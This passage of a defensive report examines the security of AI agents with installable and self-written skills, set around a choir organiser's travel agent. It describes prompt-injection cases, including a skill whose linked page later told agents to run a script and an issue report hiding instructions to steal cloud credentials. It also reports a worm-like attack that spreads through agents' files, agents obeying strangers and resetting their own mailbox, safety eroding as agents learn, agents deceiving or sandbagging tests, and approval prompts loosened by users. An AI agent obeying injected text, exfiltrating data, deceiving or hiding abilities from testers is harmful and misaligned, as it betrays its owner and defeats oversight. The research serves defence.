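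On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and caught about 250 of the malicious ones. Bhardwaj reports that SkillFortify's analysis of how information moves through a skill caught nothing that simple pattern matching missed, so the benchmark is weak evidence for the more ambitious parts of the method. Using the method on a registry would also require skill authors to write full declarations, which few now do.

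### Scanning the files

A static scan examines a skill's files without running them. Some scanners look for known patterns, such as code that reads a password file, and others use a language model to assess the skill. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, including four that public registries use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They tried each model-based scanner with three language models, and the table shows some of the results.

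| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with the model Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector with the model GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| The community tool skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Adding a language model usually helps a lot, but a more expensive one isn't necessarily better. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter blocked 30.8 percent of harmless skills, nearly five times as many as with the much cheaper Qwen3.6, but caught barely any additional malicious ones.

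NVIDIA's skillspector advises against installing up to 45.8 percent of the skills on ClawHub. Even if 5 percent of the skills were malicious and it caught every one, it would also be flagging about 43 percent of the non-malicious ones. Some of these warnings may concern carelessness rather than malice, but an owner who sees warnings on nearly half of all skills will soon ignore them.

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms. Over a third concerned access to passwords or stored settings, which the skills often had good reason to use. One scanner failed a phone-calling skill for sending its access key to the phone service that had issued it. Another flagged the instruction "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3", which only kept a multi-step job moving. When scanners that use language models missed a malicious skill, they had often detected the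 harmful part but then discounted it or rated it as minor. Better prompts raised skill-vetter's overall score in eight of nine settings.

Scanners do worst when the harm is in a skill's instructions rather than its code. The best specialised scanner that Guo and colleagues tested caught 98.4 percent of attacks through code but far fewer that worked through instructions or tried to take control of the agent. Scanner rankings also depend on the test. VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs at once, came near the bottom on the full benchmark but at the top on real malicious skills alone, because most of those belonged to one campaign that spread conventional malware. Help Net Security also reports that attackers can disguise malicious skills to get past scanners.

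### Trying it in a sandbox

A reviewer can also run the skill in a sandbox and watch what it does. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) presents SkillDetonate, which records the files an agent opens and where it sends data while using the skill. It marks passwords and other sensitive data and tracks them even when a program compresses or re-encodes them. This helps a reviewer distinguish a skill that uses a password to log in to its own service from one that sends the password to someone else.

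SkillDetonate caught 96.7 percent of the attacks in a benchmark of artificially altered skills and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of harmless skills. Without the marks, it caught almost as many attacks, but false alarms rose to 16 percent. It caught 87.3 percent of real malicious skills that could still run. The false-alarm rate probably comes from a small sample, since the rates for individual test conditions are all multiples of 2 percent, as they would be with 50 skills.

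Most of the missed skills did nothing harmful during the test. Sometimes the agent declined to follow the harmful instruction or decided that its condition did not apply. In other cases the skill needed a server or an account that no longer existed or that the researchers had not set up, and a few skills ran past the 15-minute limit. A sandbox run that shows theft is therefore strong evidence that a skill is malicious, but a clean run is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Pandey and colleagues found that half the skills in their sample could run system commands, but saw only about one in twelve do so.

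Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, combine the two approaches. A language model reads each skill in full, and only the suspicious ones are run in the sandbox. They call a skill malicious only if the sandbox log records harmful behavior, so a registry has evidence if the skill's author disputes the verdict. But a harmful skill that the model misses is never run, and neither stage will necessarily reveal what a skill could do alongside the agent's other skills.

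### Fixing the version

A check covers only the files the reviewer saw. The publisher may change them later, so the registry or owner needs a way to tell whether the agent is about to run the same files. A digital signature shows that nobody has altered the files since the publisher released them, but a malicious publisher can sign a malicious skill. OpenClaw's marketplace did not require signatures when Bhardwaj examined it.

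A harness can also record a hash of the whole skill folder when the skill is checked, then compare the folder against that hash before each run. *Cloak and Detonate* suggests this, and notes that it would break skills that update themselves.

The skill may also depend on other people's software, so the owner would need to pin those dependencies to fixed versions too. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that declared such dependencies, 2,830 left at least one version open. But pinning a version also preserves its flaws. Li, Guo and colleagues found that 78.3 percent of the skills with a flawed dependency already had it on the day they were published. Their owners need to pin a repaired version, check it, and check again when the next repair arrives.

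### Content loaded from outside

Keeping a skill's files unchanged does not prevent changes to a web page that they tell the agent to read. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm AIR had tested what happens when such a page changes after a skill has passed its checks. AIR wrote a skill presented as a way to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. It got the skill into a popular collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars (user endorsements) and advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

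The skill included an instruction to follow the setup steps on a page that AIR controlled. At first the page led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe. AIR later changed the page to include instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script was harmless and only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR did not need to change any of the files that the scanners had approved.

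AIR, a firm that was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The registry's page for the skill, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 27,500 installs. This makes AIR's number plausible, but an install does not show that the agent later read the changed page and ran the script. According to another entry on the same site, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), the scanner had detected that the skill downloads content from outside but still rated it safe.

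A reviewer therefore has to read the pages a skill links to as well as the skill itself, and find out who can edit them. If a page contains fixed setup instructions, the reviewer can copy them into the skill and remove the link. This doesn't work for the skill Marta's agent took from the forum, which tells the agent to visit a page every morning for advice on fares. A copy would be out of date within days, and Marta won't read the page each morning before her agent does. She can look for a skill that fetches only prices from a known company, or do without the advice.

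### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 new skills, of which 1 percent, or 100, are malicious. It tests every skill in a sandbox that catches 97 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. The test catches 97 malicious skills, misses 3, and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About two thirds of the flagged skills are therefore harmless, even though the test classifies about 98 percent of all skills correctly.

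The result changes little at the 87 percent catch rate for real malicious skills. The registry then catches 87 and misses 13, with the same 198 false alarms. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured, every scanner they tested except ClawHub's own rules would produce many more false alarms. ClawHub's rules blocked no harmless skills but caught few malicious ones.

| Check | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
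|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, 97% caught, 2% false alarms | 97 | 3 | 198 | 33% |
| Sandbox, 87% caught, 2% false alarms | 87 | 13 | 198 | 31% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93 | 7 | 624 | 13% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95 | 5 | 1,762 | 5% |

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. If the rate is 0.16 percent, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found, 16 of the 10,000 skills are malicious. The better sandbox catches 15 or 16 of them but also raises about 200 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 14 is correct. During ClawHavoc, when 11.9 percent of the skills on ClawHub were malicious, nearly nine in ten alarms would have been correct.

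If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each alarm, the 295 alarms in the first calculation take about 98 hours to review. A registry that instead blocks every flagged skill without review turns away two honest authors for each malicious one. The sandbox runs, at about two and a half minutes each, would take one machine more than 17 days, though a registry can run many at once.

The registry could instead block only the skills that both skill-vetter and the sandbox flag. If the two made their mistakes independently, this would catch about 90 malicious skills, miss 10 and block only about 12 harmless ones. However, an unusual but harmless skill is likely to look suspicious to both, so the real number of false alarms would probably be higher.

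None of these figures includes a skill like AIR's, which did nothing harmful on the day of the test. The registry would have correctly counted it among the 9,702 harmless skills that passed.

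## Re-testing an agent after it has learned something new

Suppose that in July, a month after the move, Marta's agent spends an afternoon successfully booking a night train for 40 singers, and learns that the railway's website accepts groups only in blocks of ten. Hermes Agent then saves the procedure as a skill. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that it does this automatically after a long task or a corrected error, provided the agent judges that it succeeded. A background program called Curator archives skills unused for 90 days and has a language model decide which of the others to merge. Marta's skill folder can therefore change every week without her touching it.

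Marta's test in March covered one combination of model, harness, memory and skills, and only the model is still the same. Checking each skill before installation helps, but it doesn't show her how the agent behaves with all of them at once.

### Whether skills make agents better at their work

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from fields such as finance and cybersecurity. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. The agents attempted each task with and without skills that people had prepared for that kind of work, and a program checked the results. Across 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

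The harness affected how much the skills helped. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0 percent of the tasks in the Claude Code harness and 42.1 percent in the OpenHands harness. With skills, it passed 61.2 percent in Claude Code but only 53.1 percent in OpenHands. An owner who compares two harnesses before installing any skills could easily miss this difference.

In three of the pairings, agents that wrote their own skills before attempting the task, and used only those, scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them used up effort the task needed, and sometimes it confidently wrote a skill that was wrong. Hermes writes its skills after attempting a task, when it has got at least something to work, so this result is a poor guide to how well they perform.

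*SoK* (2026), an early survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller loss from self-written skills, 1.3 points, on the first version of the benchmark. It also notes that 16 of 84 tasks went worse even with skills written by people, mostly where the model already did well and the skill gave conflicting advice. The test has since changed, so the gap between 1.3 and about 10 points doesn't mean that models have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the current 87 tasks include only 79 of the 86 in an earlier set, and that some of those 79 had new instructions or files.

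All these agents received a few relevant skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested more realistic conditions by letting agents choose which skills to load, then adding distracting ones from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially, so an agent with many skills installed may benefit less from each one than the benchmark suggests.

### Whether learning makes agents less safe

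*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with several methods of turning experience into skills, including Hermes's built-in method. Each agent worked through 18 learning tasks, half of them malicious, and then three harmless ones in a new session. The researchers wiped everything except the skills between tasks, so any lasting change had to come through the skills.

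In one example, a user asks Claude Code to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, then has the agent save the script as the team's standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts on a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and sends out the settings, although nobody in that session asked for anything harmful.

In all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, the agent wrote unsafe skills. In 19 it loaded one in a new session, and in 15 it did harm in that session. Learning also made the agent more useful on harmless work in 15 combinations, so an owner who looked only at finished tasks would often have seen an improvement. With its own skill writing turned on, Hermes completed 72.4 percent of the malicious tasks, up from 43.6 percent without learning.

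Half the learning tasks were malicious, a far higher share than most owners would encounter. When Mao and colleagues replaced those tasks with harmless ones, harm in the new session fell from an average of 13.1 percent to 1.5 percent. They also ran all four agents on MiniMax-M2.7, which had the second-lowest score without skills in *SkillsBench*. A stronger model might refuse more of the malicious tasks and so save fewer bad habits.

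Harmless experience can weaken an agent's caution. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories only from harmless tasks, on websites and in simulated households, and then gave them harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than before. Adding the same amount of other text left the rates about where they had started, so the increase came from the memories and not just from longer prompts.

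| What the agent learned from | What the researchers then measured | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, saved as memories | Harmful coding requests refused (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Harmless web tasks, saved as memories | Harmful web requests carried out (GPT-4o) | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Harmless web tasks, saved as memories | Harmful web requests carried out (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 17% | 23% | Zhao and colleagues |
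| Malicious and harmless tasks, saved as skills | Harm done during harmless requests (average) | Near 0% | 13.1% | Mao and colleagues |
| Harmless tasks only, saved as skills | Harm done during harmless requests (average) | Near 0% | 1.5% | Mao and colleagues |

The second and last rows are compatible because the researchers measured different things. An agent with a harmless history rarely does harm when given an ordinary request, but it is more likely than before to comply with a harmful one. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the memories, which mostly record how to get things done and hardly ever when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

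The first row comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. The agent behaved well until round 50, but its safety had collapsed by round 60. Between those tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Telling agents to treat memories as references, not rules, helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4 to 66.9 percent.

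Condensing an agent's memory can also change the agent. When a new note would make a Hermes memory file too long, the harness merges related entries. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists a benchmark for one such failure, in which condensing memories drops the restrictions on how the agent may use a source. For example, the note "Ask Marta before using the singers' passport numbers" could be shortened to a list of the numbers.

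### Two harmless skills together

A skill that reads files on the owner's computer may be harmless, and so may one that sends messages over the internet. An agent with both can send the owner's files to a stranger. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the problem formally. Let *G*(*s*) be all the ordered sequences an agent can form from the capabilities in skill *s*, using each at most once, and let *Q* be the set of safe sequences. *G* contains one sequence for a skill that only reads and one for a skill that only sends. Together the skills allow four: read, send, read then send, and send then read. The pair is safe only if the two extra sequences are also in *Q*, and inspecting each skill alone doesn't cover those.

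If a combination of skills is safe, each skill must be safe too, because the combination includes all of that skill's sequences. But skills that are safe separately can be unsafe together, because combining them adds new sequences. The number of sequences also grows quickly. Two skills, each with two capabilities the other lacks, have eight sequences in total when kept apart and 64 when combined.

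An agent with *n* skills has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Skills installed | Pairs | Groups of three | Pairs added by one more skill | Groups of three added by one more skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 10 | 45 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 30 | 435 |

At two and a half minutes per sandbox run, testing every pair among 30 skills would take about 18 hours, and testing every group of three would take about a week. Each run would cover a single task, so a thorough test would take many times longer.

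*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough formula for how risk grows as an agent gains skills. If each of *N* paths from one skill to another leads to harm with probability *r*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. With a one-in-a-thousand risk per pair, that gives about 4 percent for 10 skills and 35 percent for 30. Real paths aren't equally risky or independent, and the paper presents the formula only as an approximation.

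*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common risky pairs of skills are. The researchers took 1,520 skills from ClawHub and kept the 651 that passed individual inspection, which form 211,575 pairs. A program flagged 22.25 percent of the pairs because the two skills together had a suspicious set of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out. People then reviewed 200 of the flagged cases with help from two language models and judged 18.2 percent, after weighting, to be real risks. Assuming that a pair's flags are either all right or all wrong, the researchers estimate that about 4 percent of all pairs are risky. At that rate, ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would contain nearly two risky pairs on average.

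A risky pair of skills does not necessarily lead to harm. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run an unknown program, and varied only the skills available. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 11 with a suspicious pair and 12 with an unrelated pair, so the suspicious pair did not make them more willing. An agent with unrestricted command-line access can already read files and send data, so for many OpenClaw users a new skill adds fewer powers than the count of pairs implies.

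Xie and colleagues tested ordinary requests instead. In each of 150 cases, one skill could only look things up, such as listing devices, and the other could change something, such as the devices' settings. They counted a trial as harmful only if the second skill acted on the same thing the first had found. On average, at most 1.4 percent of trials were harmful with one skill, compared with 33.6 percent with both.

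Models varied widely around this average. With both skills, Claude Opus 4.5 did no harm, GPT-5.4 did harm in 4.4 percent of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1 percent and DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5 percent. A model that does well on this test can still do badly on another. When a skill that appeared to review security endorsed a harmful installation, Opus 4.5 went ahead in all 401 trials, although it had refused every time without the endorsement.

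*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,500 popular ClawHub skills and connected 499 risky ones with 75,373 links. A link means only that two skills share a type of risk, so the links are much weaker evidence than the trials by Xie and colleagues.

### When to test again

Testing at every change is the most cautious option but the least practical for an agent like Hermes, whose memory may change several times a day. A narrower option is to test each new skill paired with each existing one. With 30 existing skills, that means 30 pairs and little more than an hour of sandbox runs. These tests will miss harm that arises only when three skills combine, and harm that develops only after the agent has used the new skill for weeks.

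An owner could instead re-test only when the agent gains a privilege, such as a new login, a higher spending limit or access to another folder. This rule is easy to apply and puts the effort where an error would do the most harm. But it would have missed nearly everything in the experiments on memory. The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied gained no permissions, and neither did the refund agent, which could already grant refunds. The rule would also miss a skill that always lists one hotel chain first.

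Regular sampling catches some of these changes. If an owner tests the agent monthly, the main danger is a sudden collapse just after a test, which could go unnoticed for four weeks. Small samples also miss rare failures. An agent that misbehaves on 5 percent of requests has a 60 percent chance of passing ten independent tests without an error, and it takes 59 tests to bring that chance below 5 percent.

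Finally, an owner can compare the agent with an earlier version of itself. Marta could keep a copy of the workspace from the day she approved the agent, give both versions the same twenty bookings to make with a dummy card, and look for differences in what they buy, whom they contact and when they consult her. Mao and colleagues made a similar comparison by running every task again with an empty skill library. The comparison would show a new preference for one hotel chain, which a general safety test probably wouldn't check for. It can't reveal a fault that both versions share, and some differences will be improvements.

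Comparing the two copies can also miss a change in the model they use. Both call it on its maker's servers, so if the maker replaces it, both copies change at once and still match. Marta therefore needs to keep the old results as well as the old files. If a language model judges the results, she also has to keep the same judge. When Guo, Chen and colleagues had eight models audit the same 20 skills, the share approved ranged from 55 to 95 percent, depending on the model.

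A small user could reasonably check each new skill quickly together with the skills that handle money or private data, run the comparison once a month, and run a longer test after any new privilege, harness or model. Because Hermes can write skills automatically, Marta would also have to turn that feature off or look through the folder regularly to know which skills to test.

### What a test cannot show

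A marketplace that wants to exclude agents that can get around its spending checks might ask each applicant to try. An agent that succeeds clearly has the ability. One that fails may lack the ability, or may lack only a skill that it will install later. In *SkillsBench*, the same models passed about 50% more tasks when they had suitable skills. A capable agent may also fail on purpose if it works out that failing will get it admitted.

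Better prompts and more attempts can deal with the innocent explanations, but they can't rule out the last one, because the agent that may be hiding the ability also decides how hard to try. Disguising the test as ordinary work helps only while the agent can't tell the difference. An agent can also pass a test misleadingly without any motive to do so. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists an attack in which a planted memory stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. A test without that trigger won't reveal the attack.

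Results can also go out of date when the agent stays the same but its environment changes. In the wildfire simulation by Saleh Abadi and Soh, learning became unstable and performance fell significantly once teammates, fires and equipment could change. The size of the effect may not carry over to language models, but the difficulty does. In March, Marta tested her agent against hotel websites with fixed prices. If the hotels use agents that haggle by autumn, her test did not measure whether her agent gives in too easily, and she cannot install the hotels' agents on her own machine to find out. Reid and colleagues also warn that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach.

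### Whether limits matter more than tests

These problems strengthen the case for limiting what an agent can do and relying less on predicting what it will do. Marta's card stops at 2,000 euros a month however many skills her agent has, and whether a failure comes from a bad memory, two skills interacting badly or a clever counterparty. To set the limit, she only has to know how much she can afford to lose. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their trials, and recommend isolating skills' capabilities from one another as well as checking combinations of skills at installation.

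Mao and colleagues ran a small comparison on OpenClaw between their own defence, SafeEvolve, and an existing tool, SecureClaw. SafeEvolve inspects skills when the agent writes them and again when it reuses them, and deletes the unsafe parts. SecureClaw mainly tightens the installation's settings according to fixed rules. In 150 harmless tasks in new sessions, agents with no defence did harm 32 times, those with SafeEvolve 6 times and those with SecureClaw 7 times. Agents with SecureClaw completed 60 percent of the tasks, but those with SafeEvolve completed only 40.7 percent. Agents with a gentler version of SafeEvolve completed 52 percent and did harm 8 times. The differences in harm among the three defences are too small to mean anything, but SecureClaw's fixed rules interfered less with useful work.

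Limits do little to prevent harm that an agent can cause while staying within them. The refund agent needed permission to give refunds, and a cap on each refund would not have stopped it from giving one to every customer who complained. An agent that gives up passport numbers can do all its damage in one message. Limits can also fail without anyone noticing, as when an importer turns off approval prompts, so an owner has to test the limits too. Very tight limits also remove most of the reason for having an agent.

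Even so, for an agent that rewrites its own skills, limits deserve more of the owner's effort than tests do. A passed test is good evidence about the agent as it was when tested, but Marta's agent may write another skill later that day. Tests are most useful for deciding which limits she can safely loosen, such as the rule that it must ask her before booking non-refundable rooms.

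## Limiting what an agent can do on platforms its principal does not control

Marta can limit what her agent spends on its card, but she cannot change the rules of the forum, the hotel marketplace or the railway's website. She can also choose between a narrow agent, restricted to a few tools and fixed procedures, and a general one that has to work out whom to trust.

A narrow agent is easy to control because it can do little. Reid and colleagues think it suits customer-service desks and claims processing, where the work is simple but too varied for conventional software. However, it cannot do tasks that nobody planned for. A narrow version of Marta's agent could search three hotel websites and fill in their booking forms, but it could not answer a hotel's email asking which singers were sharing rooms.

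A general agent could answer that email. It would also have to judge whether to trust the strangers it meets. Today's identity and reputation systems would give it little help, and language models are not good at noticing bad faith. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which a few players secretly work against the others. Agents playing the deceivers won 70 percent of the time, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

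### How text on one platform becomes an action on another

Marta's agent reads the travel forum every morning and can also use the choir's mailbox. Suppose a stranger posts an instruction on the forum to forward the choir's booking emails to a certain address. If the agent mistakes the post for an instruction from Marta, it forwards the emails with her login. The forum's operator can see only that an agent read a post, and the email provider only that the usual agent sent mail.

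*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces vulnerability to indirect prompt injection to the way many applications combine their developers' instructions and outside text in a single input, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks OpenClaw to summarise the problems users have reported on a project's GitHub page. One report contains hidden instructions to send the developer's cloud credentials to a stranger and delete the project's history. Because the agent has all the developer's rights, each step is an ordinary command, and nothing in the log looks like a break-in.

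Security researchers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning that someone who lacks its permissions has tricked it into misusing them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held the company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and it overwrote the bills. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes prompt injection as the same problem in agents.

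An access check can stop some confused deputies. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. The agent may read the personnel database but the employee may not, so the agent should act with the employee's permissions and refuse. Marta's case is harder because she is allowed to forward her own email, so the check would pass. *Silent Egress* (2026) identifies the difficulty as working out what the principal intended. Marta wanted the agent to read the post without following its instructions, and a list of permissions doesn't record that intention.

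### Experiments with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, accepted false identities and picked up unsafe practices from one another.

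In one case, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash gave it a made-up password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its whole email setup. It asked the researcher twice to confirm, when it should have asked its owner, then did the reset and lost access to its mailbox.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. They also gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and let many people talk to them, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against.

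In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested on a private network whether a message could get an OpenClaw agent to save harmful instructions in its own AGENTS.md file, carry them out after a restart, and pass them on to other agents. All three happened in 63 percent of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40 percent with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with MiniMax-M2.5.

The attack succeeded 82 percent of the time when one agent recommended a harmful skill to another, compared with 55 percent when it spread through a direct message and 51 percent through a link to a web page. In separate tests of up to five steps, chains that used skills averaged 4.8 steps, while chains that used direct messages averaged 3.0. Each agent reworded the message slightly, which gradually weakened it. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57 percent of trials on Hermes Agent, compared with 91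 percent for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve on a public forum, where people may notice odd requests and other messages compete for the agent's attention. The researchers also did not test any models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But the agents ran unmodified software with its default settings, and the attacker needed no access to the computers they ran on.

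### Counterparties that argue and lie

A counterparty can also sway an agent without hidden instructions, by arguing well or lying. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, had three models debate test questions for three rounds and then vote. They gave one model a wrong answer and told it to persuade the others of it. The groups' accuracy fell by 10 to almost 40 percentage points. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report the same range and found that adding debaters or rounds did not reliably help.

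Stronger models resisted better in the 2024 experiments, where GPT-4o lost at most 6 points between the first and last rounds and GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30. According to *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly. They also persuade others much more effectively when they share that reasoning. A group can also go wrong without an adversary. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that models frequently gave up correct answers after reading their peers' arguments, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

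In a more recent experiment that is closer to Marta's situation, Smith, Guo and colleagues (*Inter-Agent Influence*, 2026) had two scheduling assistants negotiate a meeting time for different users. They instructed one assistant to win its user's preferred slot by persuasion, deception or threats. When they told it to negotiate fairly instead, it won that slot in only 2.7 percent of negotiations.

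| Instructed method | Won the preferred slot | Ended with no meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Threats | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |

Persuasion and threats often backfired because the other assistant, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise and the assistant using these tactics refused it. Lying won the slot more often and caused fewer negotiations to fail. The agents in the study were told to use these tactics, so the results don't show how often a hotel's agent would lie unprompted. But a hotel could give its agent such instructions, and Marta's agent could not easily check a claim that only four rooms were left.

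### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues compare an agent to a human delegate whom the principal only partly trusts. The principal therefore limits the delegate's authority in advance and plans how to recover when something goes wrong.

Marta's agent reads the forum for tips and pays for hotels, but it never needs to do both at once. She could send a second agent, with no mailbox or card, to read the forum, and a harmful post could then mislead only that agent. But the booking agent must still read hotels' emails and pay their bills, so a malicious email could reach an agent that holds a card.

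The same principle applies to data. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which the agent handles only placeholders, such as "passport number of singer 14". Separate software fills in the real number when the message's recipient has permission to receive it. The agent can't post a number on the forum if it has never had it. It could still have the numbers sent to an approved hotel where nobody had booked a room.

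Least privilege works well when the owner knows the agent's tasks in advance. The owner of a general agent usually doesn't, and is likely to grant broad rights to avoid having to grant new ones every week.

### Separating instructions from content

The easiest way to protect an agent from injected text is to add a warning to its workspace files. Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested three sets of warnings that OpenClaw users had published, with 180 trials for each. General advice to be careful with links and outside requests lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 55 percent. A further rule that web pages, emails and other users' messages are data and never instructions lowered it only to 53 percent. Forbidding the agent to edit its own configuration at anyone else's request brought it to 37 percent. When this last rule failed, the model had usually read it in the same file as the harmful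 instructions and followed whichever was more specific.

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models, a separation that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. One model has the tools but never sees outside text. The other reads outside text but has no tools, and ordinary software passes its results along without showing them to the first. An instruction in a forum post then reaches only a model that can't act on it. This doesn't protect against lies, because the second model may correctly extract a false price. It also makes the agent clumsier, since the model that plans the work can't read the material involved.

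### Sandboxes

OpenClaw has two built-in controls that operate outside the model. One restricts which commands the agent may run, and the other runs its tools in a temporary container. Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested both against the same attack.

| Setting | Agent saved the instructions | Harmful command ran | Agent passed them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
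| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the agents from running the harmful command, but they still saved and spread the instructions, because OpenClaw uses separate functions to edit files and run commands. In the sandbox, the changes to AGENTS.md disappeared with the container at the end of the session. Useful changes would disappear too, so an agent that improves itself by rewriting such files would need another way to save its work.

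A sandbox does not protect an agent's accounts. Ash ran on a separate virtual machine, which kept the researchers' own computers safe, but the agent still lost its mailbox.

Few people seem to use these controls. In April 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues examined 50 OpenClaw configuration files that people had used and then published on GitHub. None turned on the sandbox or limited which commands the agent could run. People who publish their settings may be unusually careless, so the share of all users who use these controls could be higher. Of the 50 files, 36 were backups, and most of those required a login to reach the agent. A login keeps strangers from commanding the agent directly but doesn't protect it from messages it reads on its own.

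### A separate context for each counterparty

An agent negotiating with two hotels in one long conversation may tell the second what the first one offered. A malicious message from the first can also affect how the agent deals with the second. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping what the agent knows and reads for each counterparty in a separate context to prevent both from happening directly.

The agent still has to compare the offers, so some information must leave each conversation. If that information is limited to the price, the date and the number of rooms, there is little space for injected text. A shared memory file would undo the separation, because a note written during one conversation would appear in the next.

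Keeping contexts separate also does not stop an agent from revealing private information within a single conversation. According to Reid and colleagues, agents told to keep something private routinely disclose it while being helpful, for example when they pass on a third person's availability or justify a decision. A hotel's agent may be able to work out the choir's budget just from the offers Marta's agent turns down.

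### Caps on spending and activity

Caps limit how much an agent can spend, how often it can act and how many times it can call a tool. Shapira and colleagues told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate but didn't say when to stop, so it kept answering the same messages. A limit of ten replies an hour would have contained the problem even before anyone understood it.

Capping the length of conversations may also help against persistent attackers. In the AgentWorm trials, the attack succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 on the first attempt 54 percent of the time and within three attempts 78 percent of the time.

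The owner has to set these caps somewhere the agent can't change them, such as at the bank rather than in a workspace file. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are hard to choose. A cap must be high enough for the busiest legitimate day, so a thief can also act up to that limit.

### Human approval

An agent can ask its principal for approval before taking actions with serious consequences. Reid and colleagues suggest defining these actions in advance, for instance as purchases above a certain amount. They also propose a clearance period, during which the principal can cancel a deal before it takes effect. Both measures make the agent slower.

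Human approval fails as a safeguard when people get tired of giving it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues found a GitHub complaint from an OpenClaw user who was spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and loosened the setting. Another user reported that choosing "always allow" for one harmless command had approved the program that runs all commands, so the check no longer stopped anything.

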